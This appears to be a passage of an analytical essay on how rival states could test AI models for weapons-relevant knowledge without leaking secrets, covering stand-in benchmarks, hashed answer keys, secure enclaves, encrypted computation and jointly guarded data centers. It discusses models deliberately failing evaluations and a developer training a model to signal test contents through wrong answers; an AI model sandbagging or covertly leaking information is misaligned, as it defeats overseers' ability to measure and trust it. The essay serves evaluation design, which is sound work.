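A question in a weapons test can teach the host how to build a weapon, whereas an arms inspector's request may only give away a suspicion. Suppose a banned process has ten steps and amateurs nearly always fail at the sixth. A good test concentrates on that step, because a model that can't explain it isn't much help to anyone. But the questions then show readers where the difficulty is, and the answer key shows them how to get past it. Grading can be dangerous even if the key stays secret, because someone with five plausible ideas can submit them all and see which one the grader accepts. Finding out in a laboratory might take months.

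The model's answers need protection too, because the log of a successful attempt contains a solution.

The harm from a leak depends on who receives it. A government that already has nuclear weapons would learn little from a question about building a simple one, but a terrorist group might learn a lot, and any engineer who can read the test logs could leak the question to such a group. The danger also lasts longer in some fields than in others. Nobody can issue a fix for a method of making a pathogen more dangerous, but a hacking task built on a secret software flaw becomes mostly harmless once users install the fix. Evaluators can therefore test hacking on flaws that manufacturers have already fixed.

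### Harmless stand-in questions

One solution is to ask about things close to the dangerous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) published 4,157 multiple-choice questions of this kind on biology, chemistry and hacking. Some cover knowledge a person would need before starting on a weapon. Others cover neighboring topics, or single components without the whole. Experts removed any question they considered sensitive, and two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question. The set cost over $200,000, or roughly $50 a question. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models forget selected knowledge, reports 3,668 questions in a later release.

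Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but one with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows. Suppose 10 of 100 models could help build a weapon. All 10 score high on the stand-ins, but so do 45 of the 90 harmless models. Every model with a low score is then harmless, while one with a high score has only a 10 in 55 chance, or 18%, of being dangerous.

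Li and colleagues used the 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive to check whether their published questions were good stand-ins. They gave both sets to two models, before and after a procedure meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Each time, the models did about as well on the withheld questions as on the published ones. The procedure cut the larger model's score on the published biology questions from 76.3% to 30.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

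This is encouraging, but a score of around 76% on 122 questions has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Also, no one was trying to make the two sets of scores diverge. A hostile developer could do that by training its model to fail only the published questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that a lower score on these questions doesn't show that a hazardous ability is completely or robustly gone.

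Evaluators can also split a dangerous project into steps and test each one separately. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which presents a set of biology tasks for AI agents, recommends choosing tasks that together cover a pathway to harm while minimizing the hazardous information in them. This avoids handing over a complete recipe, but evaluators have to guess how a model would do on the whole project. A model that succeeds at each of five steps 80% of the time would finish the project about 33% of the time if the steps are independent, but 80% of the time if the failures at every step occur in the same 20% of attempts.

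### Testing refusals without an answer key

Testers don't need the correct answers to check whether a model refuses dangerous requests. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 biology requests that they should refuse for ordinary users and 144 that they should answer. Three smaller AI models graded the responses, checking only whether each contained the kind of information requested, not whether the information was correct.

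The drawback is that a model that invents nonsense gets the same mark as one that gives working instructions. Marshall and colleagues say their results set a bound on access to information and don't measure how much real help a model would give. Refusal rates can also change quickly. When they retested four leading models in July, weeks after the first run, the rates for three had changed by 12 to 28 percentage points. A refusal also means less for an open-weight model, because users can retrain it to comply.

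The test records are still hazardous. The most permissive model answered about 95% of the requests it should have refused, so its log may be more dangerous than the requests. The grader models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, also had to read the responses. A testing state would do better to run open-weight graders on its own computers, especially if the grader needs to see an answer key.

### Restricted circulation

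Some test makers keep realistic questions and limit who gets them. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology laboratories but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists it as a private test, alongside public ones such as WMDP. The full test has 279 questions, 107 of which can be answered without an image. Each question has four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every true one and no false ones.

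Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one developer's use of such a test, giving the 107 text questions to its own open-weight model, Beam, and 12 others, most of them Chinese. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored highest with 56.4%, and Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 52%, while human experts had scored 21.1%. The models also took the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which has 100 questions about pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons. All 13 beat the expert benchmark of 31%, and Beam scored highest with 61%.

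Reflection AI nevertheless rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", partly because its framework is based on whether a model adds to the risk from comparable open models. The company also points out that the virology test doesn't measure laboratory work or how much a model improves a person's results. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomized trial that did measure this, in which novices tried virology-related laboratory procedures with or without help from mid-2025 models. The trial found no statistically significant overall benefit, despite signs of one on some subtasks. Many people in both groups failed to finish, which would have made a real benefit hard to detect, and today's models are much stronger than those in the trial.

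Every model Reflection AI tested would therefore reach a threshold set at the level of human experts, so the threshold would not show which models could help someone in a laboratory. A harder test might distinguish between them, but its questions would probably be more hazardous.

Restricted circulation depends on recipients keeping to the terms. *BioDisclose* (2026), a biomedical safety benchmark, has typical access terms. Applicants state their purpose, affiliation and plans for handling the data, and approved users agree not to redistribute restricted material or use it to make models more capable. Marshall and colleagues propose further vetting for anyone who wants their most hazardous prompts. These conditions may work for a university laboratory, which has a reputation to lose, but they would give a testing state little protection if the recipient were a developer working with a rival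 government.

### Indicators drawn from classified knowledge

Nuclear weapons are a harder case because much of what an expert would ask about is classified. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which manages the US nuclear weapons stockpile, leads government testing of advanced models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the Department of Energy's *AI* page. The NNSA began working with Anthropic in April 2024. That October, President Joe Biden called for AI safety tests in classified settings, as Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported.

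Anthropic says that NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous information out of its Claude models in a secure environment. The NNSA then wrote a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list's classification level low enough to share the list with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into the two groups.

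The two sides also had to test the classifier without exchanging secrets. Anthropic didn't want to hand over its users' conversations, and the NNSA couldn't hand over classified material. So Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated more, over 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labeled them correctly, and Anthropic improved the classifier and repeated the process.

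In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms. It was right on 96.2% of all prompts. Since every error was a missed weapons prompt, the share of such prompts in the test must have been about

$$\frac{1-0.962}{1-0.948}\approx73\%.$$

If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier with a 3.6% false alarm rate would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of them. Even a low false alarm rate matters because real conversations about building nuclear weapons are rare. If one nuclear conversation in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others, more than nine in ten of its alarms will be false. Anthropic found false alarms after deploying the classifier, some of them set off by conversations about news from the Middle East. Reviewing several flagged conversations together helped identify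 these as harmless.

The published figures measure the classifier, not how much Claude knows about nuclear weapons, but a testing state could use the same approach on a foreign model. Its experts could write unclassified questions from the indicators, send them through the rival's API, and grade the answers at home using everything they know, without revealing classified knowledge to the rival. But the questions would be less precise, because the experts couldn't ask directly about the step they knew to be hardest.

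The method also requires experts to write a list that is specific enough to be useful but vague enough to share. Anthropic and the NNSA were on the same side and had already worked together for a year. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* is meant to give leading AI companies a shared understanding of nuclear threats and how to test for them, but this is cooperation within an industry, not between rival states.

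### Releasing only a score

The testing state can use its most sensitive items and publish only the result. For a test of 100 pass-or-fail items, an overall pass or fail carries at most one bit of information. A total score has 101 possible values, so it carries at most $\log_2 101$, or about 6.7 bits. A list of which items the model passed can carry up to 100 bits.

Even results broken down by topic can be hazardous. Marshall and colleagues found that one group of requests accounted for 42% to 45% of the mistakes made by the four models that were best at refusing. Most of the 52 models answered every request in that group. They published these figures but withheld the topic's name, which would have told an attacker what to ask about. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is similarly a redacted version of an internal document containing information that could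 help attackers.

Publishing only a score keeps the answer key and the model's answers from the public, but it does not hide the questions from a developer that receives them through its API.

### Publishing the answers as hashes

Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposes a way to let anyone check an answer without publishing the key. It uses a hash function, which turns a text into a string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, but there is no practical way to work backward from the string to the text. Websites store passwords like this. If $q$ is the question and $a$ the answer, the published string is

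$$h=H(q,a).$$

The procedure has five steps:

1. Each expert writes questions and answers, hashes each answer together with its question, and sends the questions and hashes to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions, without the hashes. The experts answer the ones they can, hash their answers and send them back.
3. The auditor discards any question that too few experts answered, or on which their hashes disagree.
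4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions and hashes.
5. A model's owner has the model answer the questions, hashes the answers in the same way, and counts the matches.

The auditor can therefore check that the experts agree without reading their answers. But changing one character of an answer changes its whole hash, so every question needs a short answer that experts would write identically, such as a standard name. This means evaluators can't ask a model to explain a procedure or find a fault in one, though these are often the abilities they most want to know about.

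A more serious weakness is that anyone can keep guessing. If a question has a million plausible answers and each guess takes one second of computing, trying them all takes

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{86{,}400}\approx11.6\text{ days}.$$

Bricman suggests a deliberately slow hash function that takes about a minute per guess on one core of an ordinary processor. A million guesses then take almost two years on one core, but less than 17 hours on 1,000 cores, which any government could afford. Including the question in the hash at least forces the attacker to start again for each question.

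A strong model shortens the search much further. Suppose its first guess is right on 10 of 100 questions, but its best 100 guesses include the right answer on 60. Its owner could use the hashes to check all 10,000 guesses in about a week on a single core and identify 60 correct answers, instead of having 10 correct answers mixed in with 90 wrong ones. The method is therefore weakest against the developers of the best models, which are the models a testing state would most want to examine.

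Multiple-choice questions are even easier to crack. A question with ten statements, any number of which may be true, has $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible answers. Even if all 107 text questions in the Virology Capabilities Test had ten statements, 1,000 processor cores, each taking a minute per guess, could recover the whole answer key in under two hours.

Bricman acknowledges the problem and argues that the aim is only to make extraction hard enough that attackers look elsewhere. Bricman also suggests that a model that finds the answer after a few tries already had some of the knowledge. That is true, but an attacker with 100 untested ideas can't build anything until it knows which one works. Reporting only the total number of matches wouldn't solve this, because exact totals also reveal answers.

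The questions remain readable and could draw attention to a dangerous subject. Bricman considers mixing them with less sensitive ones. But if only 10% of the questions mattered, a model could score 90% while missing all of them, or 10% by answering only those correctly. The model's owner also runs the test and can report any result it likes. If rival states used this method, it would hide the answer key from casual readers but give the tested state the questions, a way to confirm its guesses, and control of the score.

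### What a government may legally show

American law is strictest about knowledge of nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines information about their design, manufacture and use as Restricted Data unless the government has declassified it. The government has traditionally held that such information is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. On that reading, a correct answer from an AI model could itself be Restricted Data.

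The act lets the president authorize sharing weapons information with certain allies under formal agreements. An amendment from the 1990s also allows the US to give another country the Restricted Data needed to verify a treaty. Congress was thinking of nuclear arms control, and it isn't clear that a test of an AI model would qualify. An agreement on AI testing might need to state explicitly that it does, or Congress might have to change the law.

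Presidents have more freedom with most other secrets, because the rules for classifying them come mainly from executive orders. A president could show China a classified hacking task without asking Congress. Chinese evaluators would face a similar obstacle, because China's state secrets law requires official approval before anyone gives secrets to foreigners.

Unclassified questions can still be subject to export controls. The US restricts the transfer of technical data about weapons, and its policy is to refuse licenses to send such data to China. Information that is already public is largely exempt. Li and colleagues had outside lawyers assess their questions under these rules before publishing them. The Biological Weapons Convention also forbids its members to help any country make biological weapons, so a government that handed over a realistic weapons question with its answer could be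 accused of breaking the treaty.

An evaluator who typed a classified question into a rival's API would disclose it to a foreign company, which would be illegal even with a zero data retention agreement.

### When neither the item nor the model may leave

If the rival's model is open-weight, the testing state can download it and run it on a classified system. In June, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud computing environment, built with Amazon Web Services, for data up to the level of Secret/Restricted Data. A government could ask a Chinese model anything on a system of this kind. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic and the NNSA had been looking for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments, so a friendly company may bring in a closed model too, but a rival is very unlikely to.

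For a closed foreign model, the testing state can prepare at home. It runs both its classified items and a set of harmless stand-ins on many models it can download, and works out how well the stand-in score predicts the classified one. It then sends only the stand-ins to the foreign model. If the two scores have a correlation of $r$ and the classified scores vary between models with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the typical error in the prediction is

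$$\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

With a correlation of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the prediction is about 6.5 points, so a model with a predicted score of 40 could have a true score of 50. The method also assumes that the foreign model resembles domestic models. The prediction would be worthless if the developer had trained the model to fail the stand-ins.

The testing state could instead send an expert who knows the classified answers. The expert could ask unclassified questions at the developer's office, follow up on the model's replies, and judge them without writing anything down. This avoids carrying an answer key across the border, but two experts might reach different verdicts, and the host would study their follow-up questions for hints. Alternatively, the tested state's own weapons scientists could test the model with their own secret items and report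 the result, if the testing state were willing to trust them.

Bucknall and colleagues cite early evidence that a secure testing environment can keep test data private. This might allow testers to use an encrypted test item on a model at its owner's premises. But the item would then be on a machine held by the rival, and officials would still have to decide whether secrecy law let them rely on the encryption.

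## Can a test be run so that neither side sees the other's secrets?

Such a test is possible in principle. The testing state would send encrypted test items into a sealed part of a computer that already held the rival's encrypted model, and only the score would come out. In 2026 Google and several partners did something close to this with a commercial model and a secret set of questions. But the partners were on friendly terms, and the method's security depends on who made the chips and who has physical control of them.

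The owner of a closed model also has a lot to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars and noted growing calls to guard their weights for national security.

### How a secure enclave works

Whoever runs an ordinary server can read everything in its memory and can pretend to run one program while running another. An enclave is supposed to prevent both. Trask and colleagues explain in *Double Blind Evals* that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to make a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

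A test then goes roughly like this:

1. One side starts the enclave, usually on a rented cloud machine. The chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory, so the operator sees only scrambled data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.
2. As each layer of software loads, the machine calculates its hash, which changes if anyone alters the software. These hashes are called measurements.
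3. Each side sends the enclave a random number and gets back an attestation, a signed report that contains the measurements and that number. The number shows that the report is new and not a copy of an old one. The report also includes a public key that the enclave made when it started, and only that enclave can read what the two sides encrypt with it.
4. Each side compares the measurements with those of the software it has agreed to trust. To know what the software does, it needs the source code, and has to be able to rebuild exactly the same files from it.
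5. The model's owner uploads the encrypted weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads the encrypted test items and the evaluation code. Each side reviews the other's code, and nothing runs until both have approved it.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the agreed results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

The side that starts the enclave gains only the power to switch it off. A tested state could use this to stop a test that was going badly, but the testing state would notice.

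Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code so that the code review doesn't expose the model's design or the elicitation method. A program checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, such as adding two tables of numbers, and that none of these functions can send data out of the enclave.

### The Gemini pilot

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the results of this work in August. The test used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model from Google DeepMind, and questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and came from a reserve set that nobody had ever put through a model.

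According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, two evaluators tested a model without seeing its weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the answers. One evaluator, a nonprofit called the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), encrypted its prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff grade them. The other, Singapore's AI safety institute, used private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. The enclave used one NVIDIA H100, a chip for running AI models, and an Intel processor in Google's cloud. The approvals were managed by PySyft, software from OpenMined, which is also a nonprofit.

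Trask and colleagues don't report how Gemini scored, but the pilot is evidence that two organizations can complete the procedure with real secrets. That is a considerable advance on sending questions over an API.

One of several reported weaknesses is that AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code for running Gemini or check it all against the approved list. This matters because the code handles the prompts after the enclave has decrypted them. Parts of the code are proprietary, and replacing them all with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew about this limit and accepted the arrangement.

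Google also publishes the expected measurements and the source code for the enclave's operating system, but outsiders can't rebuild exactly the same files because the build process uses private signing keys. And the pilot relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation report.

Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud, supplied part of the software and helped verify the setup. This arrangement would have given little reassurance to an evaluator who suspected Google of deliberately stealing the questions. It protects much better against accidental leaks, and that may be all the protection AVERI needed.

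In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe an earlier pilot that involved no real secrets, run in 2024 by OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's test. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on one call. Transferring the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

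Legal agreements and code review were still the slow part of such a test in 2026. They would take far longer between the US and China, because each government's security services would want to examine the other's code for hidden functions.

Model size is less of an obstacle than it used to be. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it can hold at most 80 billion parameters at one byte each, and a trillion-parameter model would need at least 13 H100s. When Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024, NVIDIA's enclave protection worked on only one H100 at a time. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer systems that also encrypt the connections between chips.

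### What if one government controls the cloud and the chipmaker?

Trask and colleagues acknowledge their main assumption, which is that the cloud provider and the chipmaker won't collude against users. Together, the two could break the enclave's guarantees. The assumption is reasonable in most business deals, because a chipmaker that helped one customer spy on another would put its whole business at risk.

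Trusting the chipmaker and the cloud provider is much less reasonable when a government can give orders to both. The chipmaker could use its certification key to vouch for an ordinary computer as if it were a genuine enclave, so nobody would have to break into a chip. The cloud provider would run that computer. The rival would receive an attestation with a valid signature, see nothing wrong, and encrypt its secrets for a machine whose operator could read them.

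Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, and so are Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which rent out machines with these chips. If the US wanted to test a closed Chinese model, the two sides would have these options:

| Location of the machine | Chips | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| United States | American | The US could arrange to read the Chinese weights |
| China | American | China could attack the hardware to read the test items, and might suspect the chips of having hidden functions |
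| China | Chinese | China could arrange to read the test items |
| Third country | American | The US could still use the chipmaker, and either side could put pressure on the host |

If China wanted to test a closed American model, an American cloud would be just as bad for China, because the US could read the test items there.

Combining American and Chinese chips in one machine wouldn't help, because the secrets would pass through both chips in readable form and one compromised chip would be enough to leak them.

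Running the test on American chips in a Chinese building seems to be the fairest arrangement. A hidden function in the chips would be of little use if China controlled every cable leaving the room, and the testing state could trust the chips' signatures. But the arrangement only works if the chips can resist tampering by engineers who have unlimited time and physical access.

Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that a test could keep each side's secrets from the other, because NVIDIA hadn't designed its protection to resist advanced physical attacks and AI chips hadn't had enough real-world testing to be trusted. They thought even a basic secure evaluation might be years away if the flaws couldn't be fixed. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reported that security researchers had since shown that someone with physical access can cheaply defeat the latest enclave protections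 from all three leading chipmakers.

Designers of enclave systems often leave such attacks out of their plans. *PAL\*M* (2026), which describes how to use an enclave to certify facts about a model, puts physical attacks on the hardware out of scope. That is sensible for a company that rents machines from a reputable cloud provider, but not for a state whose rival owns the building. Such a state should probably send in only items it could accept the rival seeing.

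### Is the right model inside?

Even a perfect enclave would contain whichever model the developer chose to upload. That might not be the model the rival actually uses, which is the one the testing state wants to know about.

Scher and Thiergart suggest having the enclave hash the weights and code, then comparing the result with a hash of the deployed model. This comparison is useful only if the deployed model also runs on hardware that the testing state trusts. A test needs only a few secure machines, but a widely used model may run on many thousands. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, calculate that replacing four million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

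If the public can use the model, the testing state can run an easier check by sending some harmless questions over the API and seeing whether the answers resemble those of the model in the enclave. But this can't rule out a stronger model that the developer keeps to itself.

The enclave also doesn't stop a model from deliberately failing a test. The hacking model in the UK auditing contest would have failed inside an enclave too. The two sides could approve code for retraining such a model to bring out its ability, but Scher and Thiergart expect such tests to be much more complicated to specify in advance.

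### Calculating with encrypted numbers

Another approach, secure multi-party computation, does not require trusting a chip. Each side keeps its own computer, and the two sides calculate a result together without showing each other their data.

Suppose the tested state has a secret number $x$ from its model, and the testing state has a secret number $y$ from a test item. Each side splits its number into two random-looking shares that add up to it, and gives one share to the other side. The arithmetic wraps around at some large number, like hours on a clock, so a single share reveals nothing. To add $x$ and $y$, each side adds the two shares it holds.

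Multiplication is harder. The two sides need shares of two random numbers, $u$ and $v$, and of their product $w=uv$, without either side knowing the numbers themselves. They then reveal the differences $d=x-u$ and $e=y-v$, which also look random. The product they want is

$$xy=(u+d)(v+e)=w+eu+dv+de.$$

Both sides know $d$ and $e$, so each can calculate its share of this sum. But the multiplication required them to exchange messages, and a language model needs billions of multiplications for every word. Someone also has to prepare the random numbers, which takes either more computation or a helper that both sides trust.

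In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) measured how long this takes, using more efficient methods based on the same general idea. They ran a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 5,153 questions that each asked for the last word of a passage. Each question took 0.053 seconds when a trusted third party's computer held both the model and the questions, 0.054 seconds in an enclave, and 12.3 seconds with encrypted computation, about 230 times as long as with the third party.

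The full set of questions would take less than five minutes to run in an enclave and nearly 18 hours with encryption. The encrypted run would also require the two computers to exchange about 199,000 gigabytes of data, or 39 gigabytes per question.

This is tolerable for one-word answers, but the hacking test needs far more text. If the model made fifty attempts at each of 100 items and wrote 20,000 words per attempt, it would write 100 million words. At 12.3 seconds per word, that would take the same pair of machines 39 years. These figures are from 2024, and Rajore and colleagues note that the methods keep improving, but they would have to become enormously faster to make the hacking test practical.

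The fastest methods also assume that both sides follow the agreed procedure, and a rival state might well cheat. Other methods protect against cheating. Both sides also have to know the model's architecture, the general plan of how its parts connect, even though the weights stay secret.

Using a trusted third party would be much faster, if the two states could find one. It would hold both states' secrets, which would make it an attractive target for spies. The CIA's infiltration of UN inspection teams in Iraq is a discouraging precedent.

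### Proving a score without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs to verify that a model achieved the score its owner reports.

The model's owner first publishes a hash of the weights, $H(W)$. For each test item $x$, the owner runs the model to get an answer $y=f(x,W)$, then generates a proof that weights with that hash produce $y$ from $x$. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

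Producing the proof is very slow. South and colleagues tested a language model with only 250,000 parameters, and proving each token (a word or part of a word) took about 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key, though anyone could check the finished proof in under three seconds. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 is 28,000 times larger, so each token would take about two and a half years if the time grew in proportion. South and colleagues built their system to handle almost any kind of model, and more specialized or more recent systems may be much faster.

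For a testing state, the main difficulty, ahead of speed, is that the model's owner runs the test and so has to see the questions. South and colleagues treat the test set as public by default. They also discuss private benchmarks, but these would be hidden only from the public, and whoever runs the model would still see them.

The method could still be useful for test items that the testing state is willing to use only once. The developer would publish the hash of its weights before the testing state sent the items. The developer couldn't then retrain the model for that test, because any change to the weights would change the hash. This protects the weights without relying on a rival's chips, but every test uses up a full set of items.

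The developer also wouldn't have to prove every answer. South and colleagues suggest giving the answers immediately and producing proofs later, if someone challenges them. Suppose the developer has replaced 11 of the model's 100 answers with false ones, and the testing state demands proofs for 20 items chosen at random. The chance of catching at least one false answer is

$$1-\binom{89}{20}\Big/\binom{100}{20}\approx93\%.$$

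If the developer had instead trained the model to fail those 11 items before publishing the hash, every proof would be valid.

### A data center with two sets of guards

The low-tech alternative is to put the model and the test on a computer that both states guard. Scher and Thiergart call this a mutually trusted data center. Baker and colleagues call it a "trusted cluster" and describe how it might work.

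The testing state would supply the chips, operate them in a closed room and keep the other side away from them. The tested state would control everything outside the room. Its guards would block cables and radio signals, search people on the way out, and supervise the operators to make sure their screens showed only what both sides had agreed on.

This arrangement protects weights better than it protects small secrets. A trillion parameters at one byte each fill a thousand gigabytes. If the tested state let only one kilobyte a day out of the room, sending the weights out would take 2.7 million years. But 100 test items of 2,000 characters each fill only 200 kilobytes, and a guard with a hidden camera could steal them in an afternoon, so their secrecy depends on how secure the inner room is. The operators could also learn something about how the rival's model works and remember it.

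The tested state would worry that the chips had kept a copy of its model's weights, but the two sides could destroy the chips after each test. Baker and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000, so the 13 needed to hold a trillion parameters would cost $390,000. The other equipment, the building and the guards would add to that, but a great power should be able to afford the total.

| Method | Model size reached | Cost | Main weakness between rivals |
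|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | 7 billion parameters in TRUCE, but larger models should work | 0.053 seconds per question | Both sides have to find a party they trust |
| Secure enclave | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one H100 | About 1% slower than the third party in TRUCE | The host can attack the chips, and a government can put pressure on their maker |
| Encrypted computation | 7 billion parameters | About 230 times slower, with 39 gigabytes exchanged per question | Far too slow for long tasks |
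| Zero-knowledge proof | 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per token | The developer sees the test items |
| Jointly guarded data center | Not yet built for this purpose | $390,000 in chips for a trillion parameters, plus the building and guards | Each side has to trust its own guards and searches |

A guarded room also allows tests that are awkward in an enclave. Evaluators could retrain the model, examine its internal workings and change their plans halfway through. If the two sides can't agree on such a room, Scher and Thiergart's fallback is to have inspectors with access to the code watch the developer's own tests, although this could expose both sides' secrets.

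The guarded room is probably the most realistic option for two rivals that want to test a closed model in the next year or two, because it depends on locks, searches and suspicion, which governments already understand.

### Who builds the measuring device?

Nuclear arms control faced the same problem. Inspectors can check whether a sealed container holds a warhead by measuring the radiation coming through its walls, but a full reading could reveal the warhead's design. Scientists developed the information barrier, a device that takes the reading, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only a green or a red light. The US, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built one together.

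The difficulty is deciding who builds the device. The host will worry that a device built by the inspectors secretly records the full reading, and the inspectors will worry that one built by the host always shows a green light.

One remedy is to agree on a simple design and build extra copies. Suppose the host builds 20, and the inspectors randomly pick one to use and ten others to take apart. If the host has rigged one copy, there is a 1 in 20 chance that the inspectors will use it and a 1 in 2 chance that they will find it among the ten they take apart. Rigging more copies makes discovery more likely without improving the host's chance of getting a rigged copy used undetected. The host won't let the inspectors take home the copy they used, because it has been exposed to the secret.

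Baker and colleagues recommend much the same for devices that monitor AI chips. Both sides would use one open design, keep it as simple as possible, scan every device and take a random sample apart. They warn that this approach is harder to apply to the chips that would analyze the data. It would be harder still for the chips that run the model. A radiation detector can be simple enough for an expert to understand completely, but an AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, and a hidden function could occupy a tiny fraction of them.

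Some researchers are trying to move the checking to simpler equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device for the cable that connects a data center to the outside world. The device would hash and timestamp all the traffic, and the operator could later show that its declared work matched the record. This could help confirm which model a company was running, but the device is only a schematic design, and it wouldn't hide a test from the model's owner.

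Nuclear inspectors also knew what they were measuring. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two looked identical from the outside, but the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons outside the missile's canister. No instrument can detect a dangerous ability in a set of weights, so an information barrier for AI has to contain a whole test, which may not measure that ability well.

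### What still gets out

The biggest leak in the Gemini pilot was intentional, since AVERI's staff needed the model's full answers to grade them. Between rivals, this could seriously harm the tested state, because the testing state's developers could train on those answers. In the hacking test described above, the testing state would receive 100 million words of the rival model's best work.

The two sides could agree to grade the answers inside the enclave and release only the score. But then the evaluators couldn't check for grading errors, and they would have to trust an automatic grader with their most important judgments. As a compromise, the two sides could agree to release a few answers chosen at random.

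Even total scores can reveal answers if the developer can submit many versions of a model. Scores for each item would also let a dishonest developer smuggle out information. It could train the model to get a harmless question wrong whenever the test also contains questions about a particular virus. If the developer then saw that question marked wrong, it would learn that the testing state was worried about that virus.

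The operator of the machine can also see how long the test runs and how much encrypted data goes in and out. The running time can reveal whether the model refused a request, because a refusal usually takes seconds, while a serious attempt to break into a computer might take hours. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* warns that when a test needs a cluster of chips, the timing of messages between them could reveal details of the model as well. Evaluators can hide some of this by making every item take the same time and every message the same length, but padding each refusal to three hours would be very expensive.

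The targets of a hacking test also have to be inside the enclave, because the enclave has no internet connection. The target software can go in as encrypted data, but if the approved code includes a simulator for water pumps, the tested state knows the subject of the test before it starts.

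## Why should anyone believe results from a secret test?

The two states that run a sealed test might believe its result, but everyone else sees only a score. Ordinary tests already have this problem. In April 2026, CAISI ran the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own cloud hardware, and in May it reported that the model was about eight months behind the leading American ones. According to DeepSeek's own figures, the model was roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were two months old, but CAISI thought it was closer to the eight-month-old GPT-5.

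CAISI used nine benchmarks, two of them non-public. These are six of the results:

| Benchmark | Items | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (contest math) | Public | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Public | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Public | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
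| PortBench (translating programs) | Non-public | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (grid puzzles) | Semi-private | 79% | 63% | No score | 46% |

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek tie on the math contest, but GPT-5.5 leads by 34 points on PortBench and 33 on ARC-AGI-2. The rest of the table weakens one obvious explanation, that DeepSeek trained to the public tests.

### What could explain the gap?

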